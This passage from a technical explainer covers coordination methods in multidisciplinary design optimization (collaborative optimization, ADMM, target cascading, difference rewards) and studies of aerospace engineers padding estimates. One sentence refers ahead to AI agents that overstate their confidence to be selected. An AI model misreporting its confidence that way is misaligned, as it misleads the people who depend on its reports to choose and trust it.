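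Martins and Lambe are more favourable, calling a small tolerance, usually 10⁻⁶, the simplest and most effective adjustment to the method. A discrepancy slightly above zero has a slope, so the multiplier exists again, and the mismatch does no harm if other errors in the models are larger. In the middle column of the table, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ gives an answer only about 1 percent too low, which supports their view. But the last column shows that the same tolerance doesn't fix a run that starts where both disciplines already match their targets.

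Choosing the tolerance is also harder than it looks. Because the discrepancy is half a squared distance, a limit of 10⁻⁶ allows a mismatch of about 0.0014. An engineer who can tolerate a one-kilogram error in an aircraft's weight needs the multiplier to convert that into a tolerance on the discrepancy, but the multiplier isn't known in advance. A fully coupled analysis of the final design would show how much of an improvement was real, but collaborative optimization was supposed to avoid the work of building one.

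### Matching the variables directly

If squaring the distance causes the trouble, the system level could require the differences themselves to be zero, but their slopes can jump. In the one-variable problem, the lower-bound discipline's difference σ₁ − s is −s for negative targets and 0 for all others. Its slope is −1 just below s = 0, where a multiplier of 1 balances the objective's slope, and 0 just above, where no multiplier can.

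So the derivative jumps exactly at the optimum. This is typical because the best design usually lies at the limit of the targets that at least one discipline can match, where that discipline's response has a corner. On the second problem, this version found the optimum from a nearby start after about 50 optimizations in each discipline. When all targets started at −1, it got stuck at an objective of 1.096. When they started at zero, the objective was still 2.7 times its optimal value after 500 system-level iterations and more than 3,000 optimizations in each discipline.

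Direct matching also tends to produce more equations than unknowns. The one-variable problem, for example, has two equations. Both hold at any valid design, but the solver uses straight-line approximations of them, which can contradict each other at other designs and make a solvable problem look impossible.

Both versions can have problems when a discipline has two equally good ways to meet a target. For instance, if its output is the square of a private variable, then 1 and −1 both match a target of 1. As the targets change, the discipline's optimizer may jump from one solution to the other, and its reported distance may jump too. Braun and colleagues found that restarting each discipline from its previous solution helps, though this isn't guaranteed to work.

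### Repairs and their costs

Alexandrov and Lewis's alternative is distributed analysis optimization, which uses the single optimizer and provisional values described earlier. Its consistency constraints are the plain equation t₁ = a₁(s, l₁, t₂) and its counterpart for t₂, instead of squared distances. In the second problem, every constraint is then linear with a nonzero slope, and each of the two design constraints has a multiplier of about 0.10, as in the original problem.

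Braun and colleagues object that such schemes leave the experts "acting simply as function evaluators", and that one optimizer may have to handle thousands of variables and constraints. But in Balling and Wilkinson's test, one such scheme needed 240 evaluations, while the best version of collaborative optimization needed about 2,350. The scheme was also one of the two single-optimizer methods that still worked when the coupling was doubled.

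Other repairs leave the design decisions with the disciplines and replace the requirement of zero distance with a penalty on distance. Suppose the system level in the one-variable problem minimizes s plus w times the discrepancy. For negative s this is s + ½ws², which is smallest at s = −1/w. A weight of 10 gives s = −0.1, and getting within a millionth of the answer takes a weight of a million. Alexandrov and Lewis found quadratic penalties reasonably reliable on their small problems, but inefficient.

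DeMiguel and Murray's modified collaborative optimization penalizes the distance itself instead of its square. In the one-variable problem, a weight of 2 makes the objective s + 2(−s) = −s for negative s, which falls as s rises to 0. Above 0 the objective rises, so the minimum is exactly at the answer, s = 0. Any weight above 1, the multiplier of the original bound, also works, while a weight of 0.5 would let s decrease without limit. Extra variables smooth out the corner that the distance creates.

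This version has a sound theoretical basis, since methods with such penalties converge under mild assumptions, but it does not remove every kink. Belhafnaoui and Diouane (2026), in *Bayesian Algorithm for Collaborative Optimization with Application to Aircraft Design*, point out that a discipline's response still changes abruptly when a different one of its constraints becomes the limiting one. Someone also has to choose the penalty weight. Martins and Lambe report that when Brown and John Olds tried the method on their reusable rocket, a high weight kept it from improving on the initial design and a low weight made it converge poorly. Brown and Olds found no weight that gave a design close to those from other methods. This was only one test case, but it was a realistic problem that used existing engineering programs.

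Kinks in the responses can also be smoothed with an interior-point formulation, which replaces a hard limit with a penalty that rises steeply near it. *A Decomposition Framework for Nonlinear Nonconvex Two-Stage Optimization* (Lou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for problems where one optimizer sets the conditions for others. If the lower-bound discipline minimizes ½(σ₁ − s)² − μ ln σ₁, its answer is (s + √(s² + 4μ))/2, a smooth curve with no corner at zero. Standard software can then handle the upper level, though the smoothing adds a small bias. For μ = 0.0001, a target of 0 gets the answer 0.01. *On the Relationship between Bilevel Decomposition Algorithms and Direct Interior-Point Methods* (2002) proves fast convergence near the answer for a related scheme, but each subproblem there takes just one optimization step before returning to the upper level.

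Belhafnaoui and Diouane reduce the number of expensive analyses by fitting statistical models to earlier results and using the models to choose what to run next. On 50 randomized versions of a test problem, their method reached lower objective values than three earlier variants and brought the mismatches close to zero. On an airliner wing, it found a feasible design within 886 of the 1,000 evaluations allowed. An older form of this idea fitted models to the mismatches. Alexandrov and Lewis cautioned that such models make the system problem easier but also make it hard to tell which problem the optimizer is solving.

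Roth and Kroo's enhanced collaborative optimization reverses the roles of the two levels. The system level's only objective is to reduce disagreement, which for the shared variables means averaging the disciplines' preferred values. Each discipline minimizes an approximation of the overall objective, plus penalties for departing from the shared values and for violating linear models of the other disciplines' constraints.

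The one-variable problem shows why the constraint models matter. Suppose both disciplines minimize s plus a penalty of w/2 times the squared difference between s and the current shared value. Without a model of the lower bound, the upper-bound discipline always chooses a value below the current one. The lower-bound discipline can't go below 0, so the average settles at −1/w. If the upper-bound discipline has a model of the lower bound and a large enough penalty for violating it, both disciplines choose 0 and the average is the exact solution.

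In Roth's tests, this method needed fewer analyses than the original. But the disciplines must build models of their constraints, update them as the design changes and share them with everyone else, which gives up much of the privacy that made collaborative optimization attractive. A padded constraint would now also directly distort every other discipline's choices.

The penalty weights remain a difficulty because exact agreement would in theory require an infinite weight on departures from the shared values. *Enhanced Collaborative Optimization Using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* adds Lagrange multipliers to the penalties, an approach related to the augmented Lagrangian coordination described in the next section. On two analytic problems and a vehicle suspension, this method usually converged faster and found better designs than Roth and Kroo's version under comparable settings.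 It also performed much better when neither method had models of other disciplines' constraints, so multipliers can replace some of the information that disciplines would otherwise have to disclose.

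## Coordinating by prices and penalties: analytical target cascading and its relatives

Collaborative optimization takes away the disciplines' own objectives and leaves the coordinator with constraints that have no Lagrange multipliers. A coordinator can instead put a price on the shared variable and let each agent keep its objective. It can find the right price by trial and error, without seeing any agent's objective.

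### A price on thickness

Suppose agent A wants a wing thickness of 1 and agent B wants 3, and each agent's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. Each agent chooses its own copy of the thickness, x for A and z for B, and the consistency constraint is x = z. The coordinator announces a price λ. A then minimizes (x − 1)² + λx, and B minimizes (z − 3)² − λz. The price has opposite signs for the two agents because raising x increases x − z, while raising z decreases it. A's best choice is x = 1 − λ/2, and B's is z = 3 + λ/2.

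The price starts at 0. After each round, the coordinator adds half the disagreement, x − z, to it.

| Round | Price λ | A chooses x | B chooses z | Disagreement x − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.75 | 1.875 | 2.125 | −0.25 |

A negative price pays A for extra thickness and charges B for it. The price approaches −2, at which both agents choose a thickness of 2. This thickness also minimizes the sum of the two losses, and the coordinator finds it without knowing either agent's ideal. The final price is the Lagrange multiplier of the consistency constraint, so letting z exceed x by 0.01 would cut the total loss by about 0.02, or 2 per unit.

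This procedure is called dual decomposition. Boyd, Parikh and colleagues trace it to the early 1960s in *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2011). The agents can work in parallel, and each sends only its current choice.

The coordinator still has to choose how far to move the price. In this example, adding the whole disagreement instead of half would give the right price after one round, but adding twice the disagreement would make the price alternate forever between 0 and −4, with A asking for 3 whenever B asks for 1. The right step depends on how strongly the agents respond to the price, which the coordinator doesn't know in advance.

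Prices alone can also fail when an objective is linear. In the spar example from the opening section, two parts must carry a total load of 2. One part weighs two units per unit of load it carries, and the other weighs one. Suppose the coordinator offers a credit for each unit of load carried. The agent with the lighter part wants to carry nothing if the credit is below 1, and as much as possible if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every load suits it equally, so no credit makes it choose a load of 2.

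### Adding a penalty

The usual solution is to add a penalty on the squared disagreement. For the wing, the agents' combined objective becomes

(x − 1)² + (z − 3)² + λ(x − z) + (ρ/2)(x − z)²,

where ρ is a positive penalty weight. This expression is called the augmented Lagrangian. As in collaborative optimization, a squared penalty on its own needs a very large weight to force close agreement. If the price adjusts too, a small weight is enough.

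But the penalty contains both x and z, so the agents can no longer choose independently. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) deals with this by making them take turns. Each round has three steps:

1. A chooses x to minimize the augmented Lagrangian, using B's latest z.
2. B chooses z to minimize it, using the new x.
3. The coordinator adds ρ(x − z) to the price.

With ρ = 2 and B starting at 3, A chooses 2 immediately and stays there. B moves to 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, while the price moves to −1, −1.5 and −1.75, as it did before.

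ADMM also solves the spar problem. When the agents had to keep the spar strong enough at every step, they were stuck at loads of (1, 1), although (0, 2) was lighter. Suppose the coordinator instead puts a price and a penalty on any departure from a total load of 2, with ρ = 1. In the first round, the agent with the heavier part cuts its load to 0, because the weight saved exceeds the penalty, and the other agent stays at 1. The spar is now too weak, so the coordinator offers a credit of 1 per unit of load. In the second round, the agent with the lighter part raises its load to 2, which gives the best design, (0, 2).

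In general, ADMM minimizes f(x) + g(z) subject to Ax + Bz = c, where x and z are the agents' choices, f and g are their objectives, and the matrices A and B and the vector c describe linear relations between the choices. Boyd and colleagues prove convergence under two main assumptions. The first is that both objectives are convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it, so the graph can't have two separate valleys. The second is that a saddle point exists, which is a combination of design and price where changing only the design can't lower the ordinary Lagrangian (the version without the penalty) and changing only the price can't raise it.

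Under these assumptions, the disagreement shrinks to zero, the total objective approaches its best value, and the price approaches a correct value. The choices x and z may not converge without further assumptions. *Global Convergence of Unmodified 3-Block ADMM* (2015) notes that two-agent ADMM converges from any starting point and with any positive penalty weight.

The proof doesn't guarantee fast convergence. Boyd and colleagues report that ADMM often reaches modest accuracy within a few tens of rounds but can be very slow to reach high accuracy. They recommend stopping only when both the disagreement and the latest change in z are small, since two agents can agree while their common design is still moving. A simple rule for the penalty weight is to double it when the disagreement is more than ten times the measure of movement, and halve it when the measure of movement is more than ten times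 the disagreement.

### Targets passed down a hierarchy

Analytical target cascading applies penalties to a design with several levels. A car company might set targets for the whole vehicle, use them to derive targets for the suspension, and use those to derive targets for the springs. Each level returns what it can achieve. Martins and Lambe explain in *Multidisciplinary Design Optimization* that the method was built to pass targets down through levels in this way, and that the automotive industry remains its main user. If no design can meet the original targets, the method returns the one that comes closest.

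Tosserams, Etman and Rooda (2009), in *A classification of methods for distributed system optimization based on formulation structure*, write the method in a form that also covers its relatives. Let y be the system level's value for the shared variables, yⱼ discipline j's copy, and xⱼ that discipline's private variables. When the overall objective is a sum of separate parts, the problems are:

- The system level chooses y to minimize f₀(y) + Σ φⱼ(y − yⱼ).
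- Discipline j chooses yⱼ and xⱼ to minimize fⱼ(yⱼ, xⱼ) + φⱼ(y − yⱼ), subject to its own constraints.

Here φⱼ is the penalty for disagreement. The disciplines and the system level solve their own problems in turn until the design settles. The coordinator then updates the penalties and the process starts again. Because the mismatches are in the objectives rather than in constraints, as they are in collaborative optimization, the problems stay as smooth as the original one.

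The most common version uses a purely quadratic penalty. Augmented Lagrangian coordination adds a price v, making the penalty φ(q) = vq + w²q² for a mismatch q. It also works for teams without a hierarchy, and it can put prices on limits that span disciplines, such as total mass. In the usual update, described in *Numerical investigation of non-hierarchical coordination for distributed multidisciplinary design optimization* (Talgorn, Kokkolaras and colleagues, 2015), the coordinator adds 2w²q to the price v, then multiplies the weight w by 2.2 unless the mismatch has fallen to 40 percent or less of its previous size. If each agent takes one turn between updates, the procedure is a form of ADMM.

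Convergence proofs for these methods typically require a smooth objective, convex sets of allowed designs, and constraints in each discipline that don't contain another discipline's private variables. Tosserams and colleagues point out that many practical problems aren't convex. Martins and Lambe note that the main proof for target cascading with quadratic penalties assumes a convex top-level objective, and that nobody knows how this version behaves when that objective isn't convex.

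The test results are also mixed. Martins and Lambe cite one comparison in which ADMM clearly improved on quadratic penalties, and another in which an augmented Lagrangian did worse than a quadratic penalty. In the second, target cascading was competitive with other ways of dividing the problem, but all of them needed more evaluations than a single gradient-based optimizer.

Talgorn and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of optimization steps among coordination rounds, using four test problems that included a simplified airliner wing and a supersonic business jet. The total was 4,096 steps, and they tested every split from 8 rounds of 512 steps to 512 rounds of 8 steps, each from 40 starting points. More rounds brought the disciplines closer to agreement. On all but the simplest problem, however, a large number of rounds produced poor designs because each discipline had too few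 steps per round to improve its own part. A moderate number of both rounds and steps per round worked best.

### When three agents take turns

Many users assumed that ADMM would also work with three agents taking turns before each price update. Chen, He and colleagues (2013), in *The Direct Extension of ADMM for Multi-block Convex Minimization Problems*, showed that it can diverge. In their example, three agents each control one number, and together they must satisfy

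x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0,
x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ = 0,
x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 0.

The only solution is for all three numbers to be zero. The agents have no objectives of their own, so their interests don't conflict. Each round multiplies the current numbers and prices by the same matrix, whose largest eigenvalue has a magnitude of about 1.028, so from most starting points the error eventually grows by about 2.8 percent a round and doubles roughly every 25 rounds. The same thing happens with every positive penalty weight.

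Making the agents' objectives strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward at least as much as some parabola everywhere, doesn't guarantee convergence. Chen and colleagues did this by adding 0.05 times the square of each number, but with a penalty weight of 1 the largest eigenvalue was 1.0087, so the method still diverged. *Convergence analysis of the direct extension of ADMM* (2016) proves convergence when all but two of the agents have strongly convex objectives. All three agents have them in the diverging example, so such a guarantee must also restrict the penalty weight.

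Chen and colleagues also proved that the three-agent method converges if two of the agents' columns of coefficients are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. In their example, the columns are (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2), and no pair is orthogonal. If two agents with orthogonal columns take consecutive turns, neither one's choice affects the other's, so they can be treated as a single agent and the two-agent proof applies.

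This suggests organizing a larger team so that each discipline has its own copy of the shared variables and compares it only with the system level's copy. The disciplines' columns are then all orthogonal. If their objectives are also separate, ten disciplines can work in parallel as one of the two "agents", with the system level as the other. The danger arises when the disciplines all adjust the same total in sequence.

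Xu and Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery and Construction of a Counterexample*, studied two agents that draw on shared budgets, treating the unused amounts as a third agent's variables. Whether ADMM always converges in this special case had remained open because the case is so close to the two-agent problem. Using GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tool Codex, they found an example with two budgets and strongly convex objectives in which ADMM repeats the same 66 states forever. An alarm for exploding values would not detect this failure because no values grow. The AI model Kimi K3, working separately, found another example that repeats every 23 rounds.

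Changing the price in smaller steps can help. Xu and Wang prove that for smooth, strongly convex objectives and independent budget equations, a small enough price step always works. How small it must be depends on the problem, because for any step up to about two thirds of the standard size, they can construct a problem on which the method fails. This confirms a conjecture by Chen and colleagues, who had found numerical examples that diverge with steps as small as 10⁻⁸ of the standard size.

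### When an agent has two good options

Without convexity, even two agents can have trouble coordinating. Suppose A can build the wing with either of two spar concepts, one that works best at a thickness of 1 and another that works best at 5. A's loss is the squared distance from the chosen concept's best thickness, plus 1 if A chooses the second concept. B's loss is the squared distance from a thickness of 3.

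Prices alone never produce agreement here. At any price above −0.25, A uses the thin concept and asks for less than 1.125, while B asks for more than 2.875. Below −0.25, A switches to the thick concept and asks for more than 5.125, while B asks for less than 2.875. The disagreement is at least 1.75 at every price, because A's request skips the values that B could accept.

ADMM does settle, but the result depends on where it starts. With a penalty weight of 4 and an initial price of 0, starting B's copy at 1 leads to a thickness of 2 and a total loss of 2. Starting it at 5 leads to a thickness of 4 and a total loss of 3, because the penalty keeps A close to B's latest choice and A never gains by switching to the thin concept. The second run ends with the higher loss even though both agents have solved their own problems exactly and agree on the thickness.

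Engineers call such a result a local optimum. Martins and Lambe warn that different methods can reach different local optima on the same problem, and that all of them pass standard optimality tests. A single gradient-based optimizer can also stop at the worse thickness. The practical remedy is to start from several designs and compare the total loss, so the agents must disclose their losses at the end.

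### Objectives that include the effect on the whole

Prices on disagreement emerge from repeated exchanges, but a coordinator with a model of the whole system can instead calculate what each team's work is worth. In 2001, Paul Collopy proposed giving each component team an objective built from the gradient of the system's value, meaning how fast that value changes with each property of the component.

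Suppose each extra kilogram of engine reduces an airliner's value by $1,000, and each percent of fuel saved raises it by $40,000. A change that adds 30 kilograms and saves 1 percent of fuel is worth $10,000, so the engine team should make it. A team with a fixed weight limit might have to reject the same change, and would get no credit for coming in below the limit.

The gradient is accurate only near the design for which the coordinator calculated it. Suppose an aircraft needs 10 more kilowatts of cooling, so that each of the first 10 is worth $5,000 and any more are worth nothing. If two teams both receive the $5,000 figure, each may add 10 kilowatts, and half of the total is wasted. If the coordinator then recalculates the value as zero, both may remove what they added. Limiting how much each team can change between updates prevents this, for the same reason that a small price step does.

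A difference reward gives an agent credit for its own contribution. It is the system's performance minus what that performance would have been if the agent had made some default choice and everyone else had done the same. In *Modeling multidisciplinary design with multiagent learning*, Hulse, Tumer and colleagues (2018) contrast it with a local reward, based on an agent's own results, and a global reward, based on everyone's. Local rewards are usually the easiest to learn from, and global rewards match the system's goal best. Difference rewards have much of both advantages.

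The opening section's example shows why. A's cost is (x − 2)² + 2y and B's is (y − 2)² + 2x, and their total is lowest at x = y = 1. Suppose A raises the total by moving x from 1 to 2 while B lowers it by moving y from 2 to 1. The total is 7 both before and after, so A cannot detect its mistake from a global reward. With x = 2 as the default choice, A's difference reward is 4 − (x − 2)² − 2x. This reward is highest at x = 1, and A's move lowers it from 1 to 0 whatever B does. The term −2x corrects for A's effect on B. A later section describes similar corrections for language-model agents.

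A difference reward leaves bad equilibria in place because it only subtracts a quantity that the agent can't influence, so the agent ranks its options just as it would under a global reward. Two agents stuck at (1, 1) on the original spar problem would stay stuck. Calculating the reward also requires a model to predict what would have happened otherwise, and each agent needs its own prediction.

Hulse and colleagues did not test difference rewards, but they used the other two in a model of a team designing a four-rotor drone. The team's goal was to maximize the profit from ten observation flights. Each simulated designer controlled one variable, such as the twist of the propeller or the number of battery cells in series. For each possible value, the designer recorded the best result the whole drone had achieved with it. An average would have been misleading because a good battery can look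 bad when paired with the wrong motor.

Every designer therefore judged its choices by the performance of the whole drone. The local and global rewards only affected how much it experimented. The local reward gave a designer credit when its own records improved, and the global reward gave it credit when any designer's did. The local reward did better for roughly the first 5,000 evaluations but ended up worse than choosing the amount of experimentation at random. The global reward started slowly and overtook the random choice after about 75,000 evaluations.

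With the global reward, the team found better designs than a central genetic algorithm throughout a 20,000-evaluation comparison, judged by the median of ten runs. A genetic algorithm improves a population of designs by combining and altering them. This one used standard settings, and Hulse and colleagues describe the comparison as a check on their model, not a thorough contest. The result shows that dividing control of the variables need not hurt when everyone shares an objective, but it provides little evidence about agents with partial objectives.

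The team did much better when designers changed their variables at the same time than when they took turns, because some improvements required compatible changes to several parts at once. It did worst when the designers experimented gradually less, on a fixed schedule. Hulse and colleagues conclude that a team exploring an early design shouldn't settle on its choices just because time has passed.

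### An agent that exaggerates

In the thickness example, A and B each answered every price with the choice that was best for them. Suppose B instead behaves as though its ideal were 5. It answers each price with 5 + λ/2, and the price moves through 0, −2, −3 and −3.5 toward −4. Both agents end up choosing 3, which is B's true ideal. B's loss falls from 1 to 0 and A's rises from 1 to 4, so the total rises from 2 to 4.

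The coordinator can't tell that B is pretending, because B's messages are identical to those of an honest agent whose ideal is 5. The disagreement still halves every round, and the final check shows perfect agreement. The convergence theorem also holds, but for the objective B pretends to have.

Boyd and colleagues cite a result that ADMM still converges if the agents solve their problems inexactly, provided the errors shrink fast enough, for instance if their sum over all rounds is finite. This covers a program that stops its calculations early in the first rounds and becomes more precise later, but not B, whose answer to any given price is always 2 too high. Tosserams and colleagues also assume that the disciplines solve their problems accurately, but an optimization program can do this even when the objective it receives is exaggerated.

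The final thickness is the average of the two ideals that the agents act on, so A can retaliate by acting as though it wanted −3, which brings the thickness back to 1. B's best reply is to act as though it wanted 9, A's is then −7, and so on without end. There is no equilibrium, because A always wants the two numbers to add up to 2 and B wants them to add up to 6.

A coordinator would probably question a request for a negative thickness, but limiting claims to plausible values doesn't make the result fair. If believable ideals range from 0 to 6, A ends up acting as though it wanted 0 and B as though it wanted 6. The thickness is 3 again, and B gets what it wants only because it has more room to exaggerate.

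Agents can also exaggerate how much they care, as in the opening section. If A and B both report triple their true losses, the thickness stays at 2, but the price settles at −6 instead of −2. Anyone who uses that price to decide how much to spend on reducing the conflict will spend too much.

So far, the price has only been a number in the agents' calculations. If B had to pay it out of a real budget, acting as though it wanted 5 would cost B 4 per unit for a thickness of 3, or 12 in total. Acting on its true ideal would cost it only 5, a payment of 4 plus a loss of 1. But B could do even better by understating its ideal. If it acted as though it wanted 5/3, the thickness would be 4/3, and its payment and loss would total about 3.7. Charging the price therefore gives B a reason to understate its ideal instead of overstating it. Making honesty the best choice takes specially designed payments,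 which a later section describes.

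## Aerospace engineers who pad their estimates

Engineers on real projects exaggerate too, like the invented agent who pretended to want a thicker wing. Austin-Breneman, Yu and Yang (2015) interviewed twelve people at a large aerospace organization for *Biased Information Passing Between Subsystems Over Time in Complex System Design*. Ten were lead designers of subsystems such as structures, propulsion and avionics, and two were system integrators, who make the parts work together. Each hour-long interview focused on how the person fitted their work to that of other subsystems.

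### Something in the back pocket

Most of the designers independently spoke of keeping something "in my back pocket". One engineer added a 30 percent cushion to the mass reported at the start of a project and reduced it to 10 percent by the final design review. Another designer's team expected budget cuts, so it added 30 percent to its budget for tests and tasks that weren't strictly necessary and could be dropped near the end. Designers also padded volumes and completion times.

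The designers called these cushions margins, but a margin in the formal sense covers uncertainty. A designer who calculates 100 kilograms might allow 110 in case the calculation is wrong. The designers added the cushion on top of that, so they would have something to give up in later negotiations. They said they wanted to "underpromise and overdeliver", and Austin-Breneman and colleagues suspect that competition for staff and money also played a part.

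Several designers described three levels of negotiation. Engineers within a subsystem settled routine questions among themselves every day. When a question affected two subsystems, their designers talked to each other directly, and two engineers independently estimated that 80 to 90 percent of issues were settled this way. For example, one subsystem's engineers assigned every other subsystem a volume early on, and a designer who needed more space first asked the designers of neighbouring subsystems. Only 2 to 5 percent of problems reached upper management, where both sides documented the conflict and presented it to a panel.

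All the subsystem designers trusted that panel to decide well. But they did most of their padding in the direct talks, where the integrators, who were probably better able to recognize an inflated figure, couldn't see it.

Interviewees most often complained that two padded positions had led to a very poor compromise. Some designers believed that padded estimates had pushed one project into a substantially different architecture, with major cost overruns. An integrator blamed cost and schedule failures on subsystem estimates that combined conservative models with conservative inputs. These accounts are recollections, and Austin-Breneman and colleagues acknowledge that padding may not be the only cause of the poor results.

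### How padding compounds

Suppose a heavier engine needs a stronger structure, and a heavier structure needs a bigger engine. Agent A sets the structure's mass, x, to 1 + 0.5y tonnes, and agent B sets the engine's mass, y, to 1 + 0.5x tonnes. If both agents report honestly, both masses settle at 2 tonnes, as in the earlier turn-taking example.

If each agent pads its report by 30 percent, A works with 1.3y instead of y. Its reply becomes x = 1 + 0.65y, and B's becomes y = 1 + 0.65x. Both masses settle at 2.86, which is 43 percent too high. The excess is larger than the padding because B builds a heavier engine in response to A's padded report, then pads that larger figure.

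Weighing the finished parts would not reveal all of the excess weight. An engine of 2.86 tonnes needs a structure of 2.43 tonnes, so an auditor would conclude that the structure was about 0.4 tonnes too heavy, when it is almost 0.9 tonnes heavier than in the honest design.

Stronger coupling makes padding much more harmful. The table shows where both masses settle if the coefficient is 0.5 or 0.8.

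| Coefficient | Honest reports | 10 percent padding | 30 percent padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.22 | 2.86 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8.33 | Never settle |

In the last case, padding raises each coefficient from 0.8 to 1.04, and their product from 0.64 to about 1.08. Turn-taking converges only if the product is below 1, so the masses grow without limit. If only B pads, the masses still converge, but to 12.1 tonnes for the structure and 10.7 tonnes for the engine, instead of 5 tonnes each.

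Padding that shrinks to nothing does less harm. Suppose the coefficient is 0.5, the engine's mass starts at 0, and both agents pad by 30 percent in the first round, 20 in the second, 10 in the third and nothing after that. Both masses then take six rounds to come within 0.02 of the honest answer, while honest agents take four. But if the padding stops shrinking at 10 percent, as it did for the engineer who reported mass, both parts end up 11 percent too heavy.

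### Fifteen test problems

Austin-Breneman and colleagues simulated padding with two subsystems that took turns minimizing their own objectives and passing their chosen values to each other. They compared accurate reports, reports that were always 30 percent too high, and reports whose padding fell from 30 percent to zero by 10 percentage points per round. They ran each of 15 standard test problems from 100 random starting points and used the most common result. In an earlier version, presented in 2014, they averaged the number of rounds over 50 random starts.

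They measured how far each final design lay from the Pareto frontier, as a percentage of the distance between the frontier's extremes. On one typical problem, accurate reports and shrinking padding both led to designs on the frontier, while constant padding led to one 10 percent away. Most of the other problems showed the same pattern. Shrinking padding usually took more rounds than accurate reports, while constant padding usually took about as many.

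On two problems, padding didn't affect the quality of the result. The optimizer jumped to the edge of the allowed designs in a single round, and that edge happened to lie on the frontier. On four problems with cone-shaped objectives, the number of rounds varied irregularly. Constant padding seems to have ended the search early on one of them and prolonged it on the other three.

The effect of padding also depended on which subsystem did it. On a problem called DTLZ6, the result was 19 percent from the frontier even when both subsystems reported accurately. The distance rose to 796 percent when both padded by a constant 30 percent and to 773 percent when only the first did, but stayed at 19 percent when only the second did. One possible explanation is that the first subsystem hardly responded to the second's figures, so padding them had little effect. In many of the other problems, too, padding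 by one subsystem did much more harm than padding by the other, so a coordinator with limited time might do well to find out whose figures matter most and check those.

Shrinking padding works well largely because of how the simulation is set up. The padding is gone after three rounds, and the subsystems then continue with accurate reports from the point they have reached. On real teams, the interviewed engineers described early decisions, based on padded figures, that nobody could reverse later. For instance, an inflated mass estimate might lead a team to choose a complicated, expensive structure, which the teams working on other subsystems then design around.

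The simulation also gives little evidence about why anyone would pad. It multiplies each reported value by 1.3 whether or not a higher value helps the sender, so it measures the harm to the team but not the gain to the subsystem. Austin-Breneman and colleagues add that test problems may not behave like real designs, that they studied only one organization, and that their results for two subsystems may not hold for larger teams. They also assume that receivers can't recognize padding, which may be wrong for colleagues who have worked together for years.

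Subsystem teams can sometimes gain by overpromising instead of padding their estimates. A team that promises high performance or early delivery may win support even if it can't keep the promise, much like the AI agents in a later section that overstate their confidence to be selected.

### In defence of padding

If an engine turns out 20 percent heavier than its designer expected, a structure sized for 30 percent more can carry it without a redesign. Austin-Breneman and colleagues accept that padding can produce very robust systems. They suggest that gradually reducing the padding might be better than reporting accurately if time were unlimited, because engineers could use the extra rounds near the frontier to learn whether small changes would make the design infeasible.

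Spare capacity also saves work. *Design margins in industrial practice*, by Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues, found that it let designers at a truck company keep existing components when requirements changed. *Change Propagation Analysis Considering Design Margins* (Brahma, Wynn and Isaksson, 2026) calculates this benefit for a hairdryer. In its data, a change to the power supply has a 90 percent chance of forcing a change to the motor, which has a 60 percent chance of forcing one to the fan. The fan therefore has a 54 percent chance of needing a redesign along that path. If all sizes of change are equally likely and the motor has enough margin to absorb the smallest 30 percent of them, that chance falls to about 38 percent.

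Margin adds weight, takes up space and requires effort, so it matters where a team puts it. Brahma and colleagues found that the best place depends on cost and on the margin each part already has, as well as on how central the part is and how likely it is to change. A coordinator can only make that choice if the engineers declare their margins, but the truck company's engineers did not disclose how much they had added or why.

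Secrecy also makes it hard to tell useful margin from waste. *Design margins* (2019) distinguishes buffer, which covers uncertainty, from excess, the capacity left over. Someone who is told only "130 kilograms" can't separate the two. Jones, Eckert and Gericke studied a hospital where excessive margins, probably added out of habit, led to a boiler with more capacity than it needed.

Padding can improve a design by accident. In Panchal's two-designer example, honest designers settle at 1/3 and get about 0.074 each. If each reads the other's value as 30 percent higher than it is, they settle at 0.433 and get about 0.106 each. Padding helps here because it happens to push the design in a direction that their objectives don't account for, whereas in the engine example it only adds weight.

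The simplest way to keep the benefits would be to report the estimate and the margin separately. This only works if managers leave declared margins alone. The designer who padded a budget by 30 percent did so because they expected cuts, and a manager who takes every declared margin gives engineers a good reason to hide the next one.

### Discounts and tougher requirements

A receiver who knows that a figure is 30 percent too high can divide it by 1.3, which restores the honest result in the engine example. But if both agents discount honest reports, each underestimates the other's mass. Both masses then settle at about 1.6 tonnes instead of 2, and the structure may be too weak. Once discounting is routine, an honest engineer has to pad to get an adequate design. Austin-Breneman and colleagues think less experienced designers may be less likely to pad, so newcomers would suffer most.

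It can also be unclear what an estimate means. *Networked Miscommunication* (Meluso, 2020) describes interviews with 82 engineers and a survey of 128 at a large company. Some used "estimate" to mean the current state of a design, and others used it to mean a forecast of the finished product. Both meanings appeared throughout the company, and engineers unknowingly added the two kinds of figure together. A mass estimate that looks padded may therefore be a forecast of the finished product's mass.

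Some systems engineers respond to padding by demanding more than they expect to get. Meluso and Austin-Breneman (2018), in *Gaming the System*, heard about this from seven aerospace practitioners with an average of 30 years' experience. One explained that subsystem engineers who can easily meet a requirement will say only that they can meet it, even if they could do twice as well.

*A Principal-Agent Model of Systems Engineering Processes with Application to Satellite Design* (Safarkhani, Kattakuri and colleagues, 2019) gives a separate reason for tough requirements. In its model, a systems engineer pays each subsystem engineer a fixed amount plus a bonus for meeting a stated requirement. More effort improves quality on average, but chance also affects it. If chance typically shifts quality by 10 percent of the true requirement, an engineer who aims exactly at that requirement falls short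 half the time, while one who aims at a requirement set 20 percent higher falls short of the true one only about 2 percent of the time.

Safarkhani and colleagues find that the best requirement to state is higher than the true one when uncertainty is small or moderate. When uncertainty is large, it is lower, because otherwise the engineers would expect to lose money and refuse the job. The model assumes that everyone knows how effort affects quality, so the engineers have no private estimate to pad.

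### Stopping when the number looks right

Meluso and Austin-Breneman tested the response to padding in a model of FireSat, a standard example of a spacecraft design. Seven agents each estimate the mass of one subsystem, and a systems engineer adds up the estimates. Each agent has the average and spread of the masses of similar subsystems on past spacecraft. It draws random values from that historical distribution and averages them. Each draw takes effort, but more draws make the average more reliable, and 25 of them cut the uncertainty to a fifth of the original spread.

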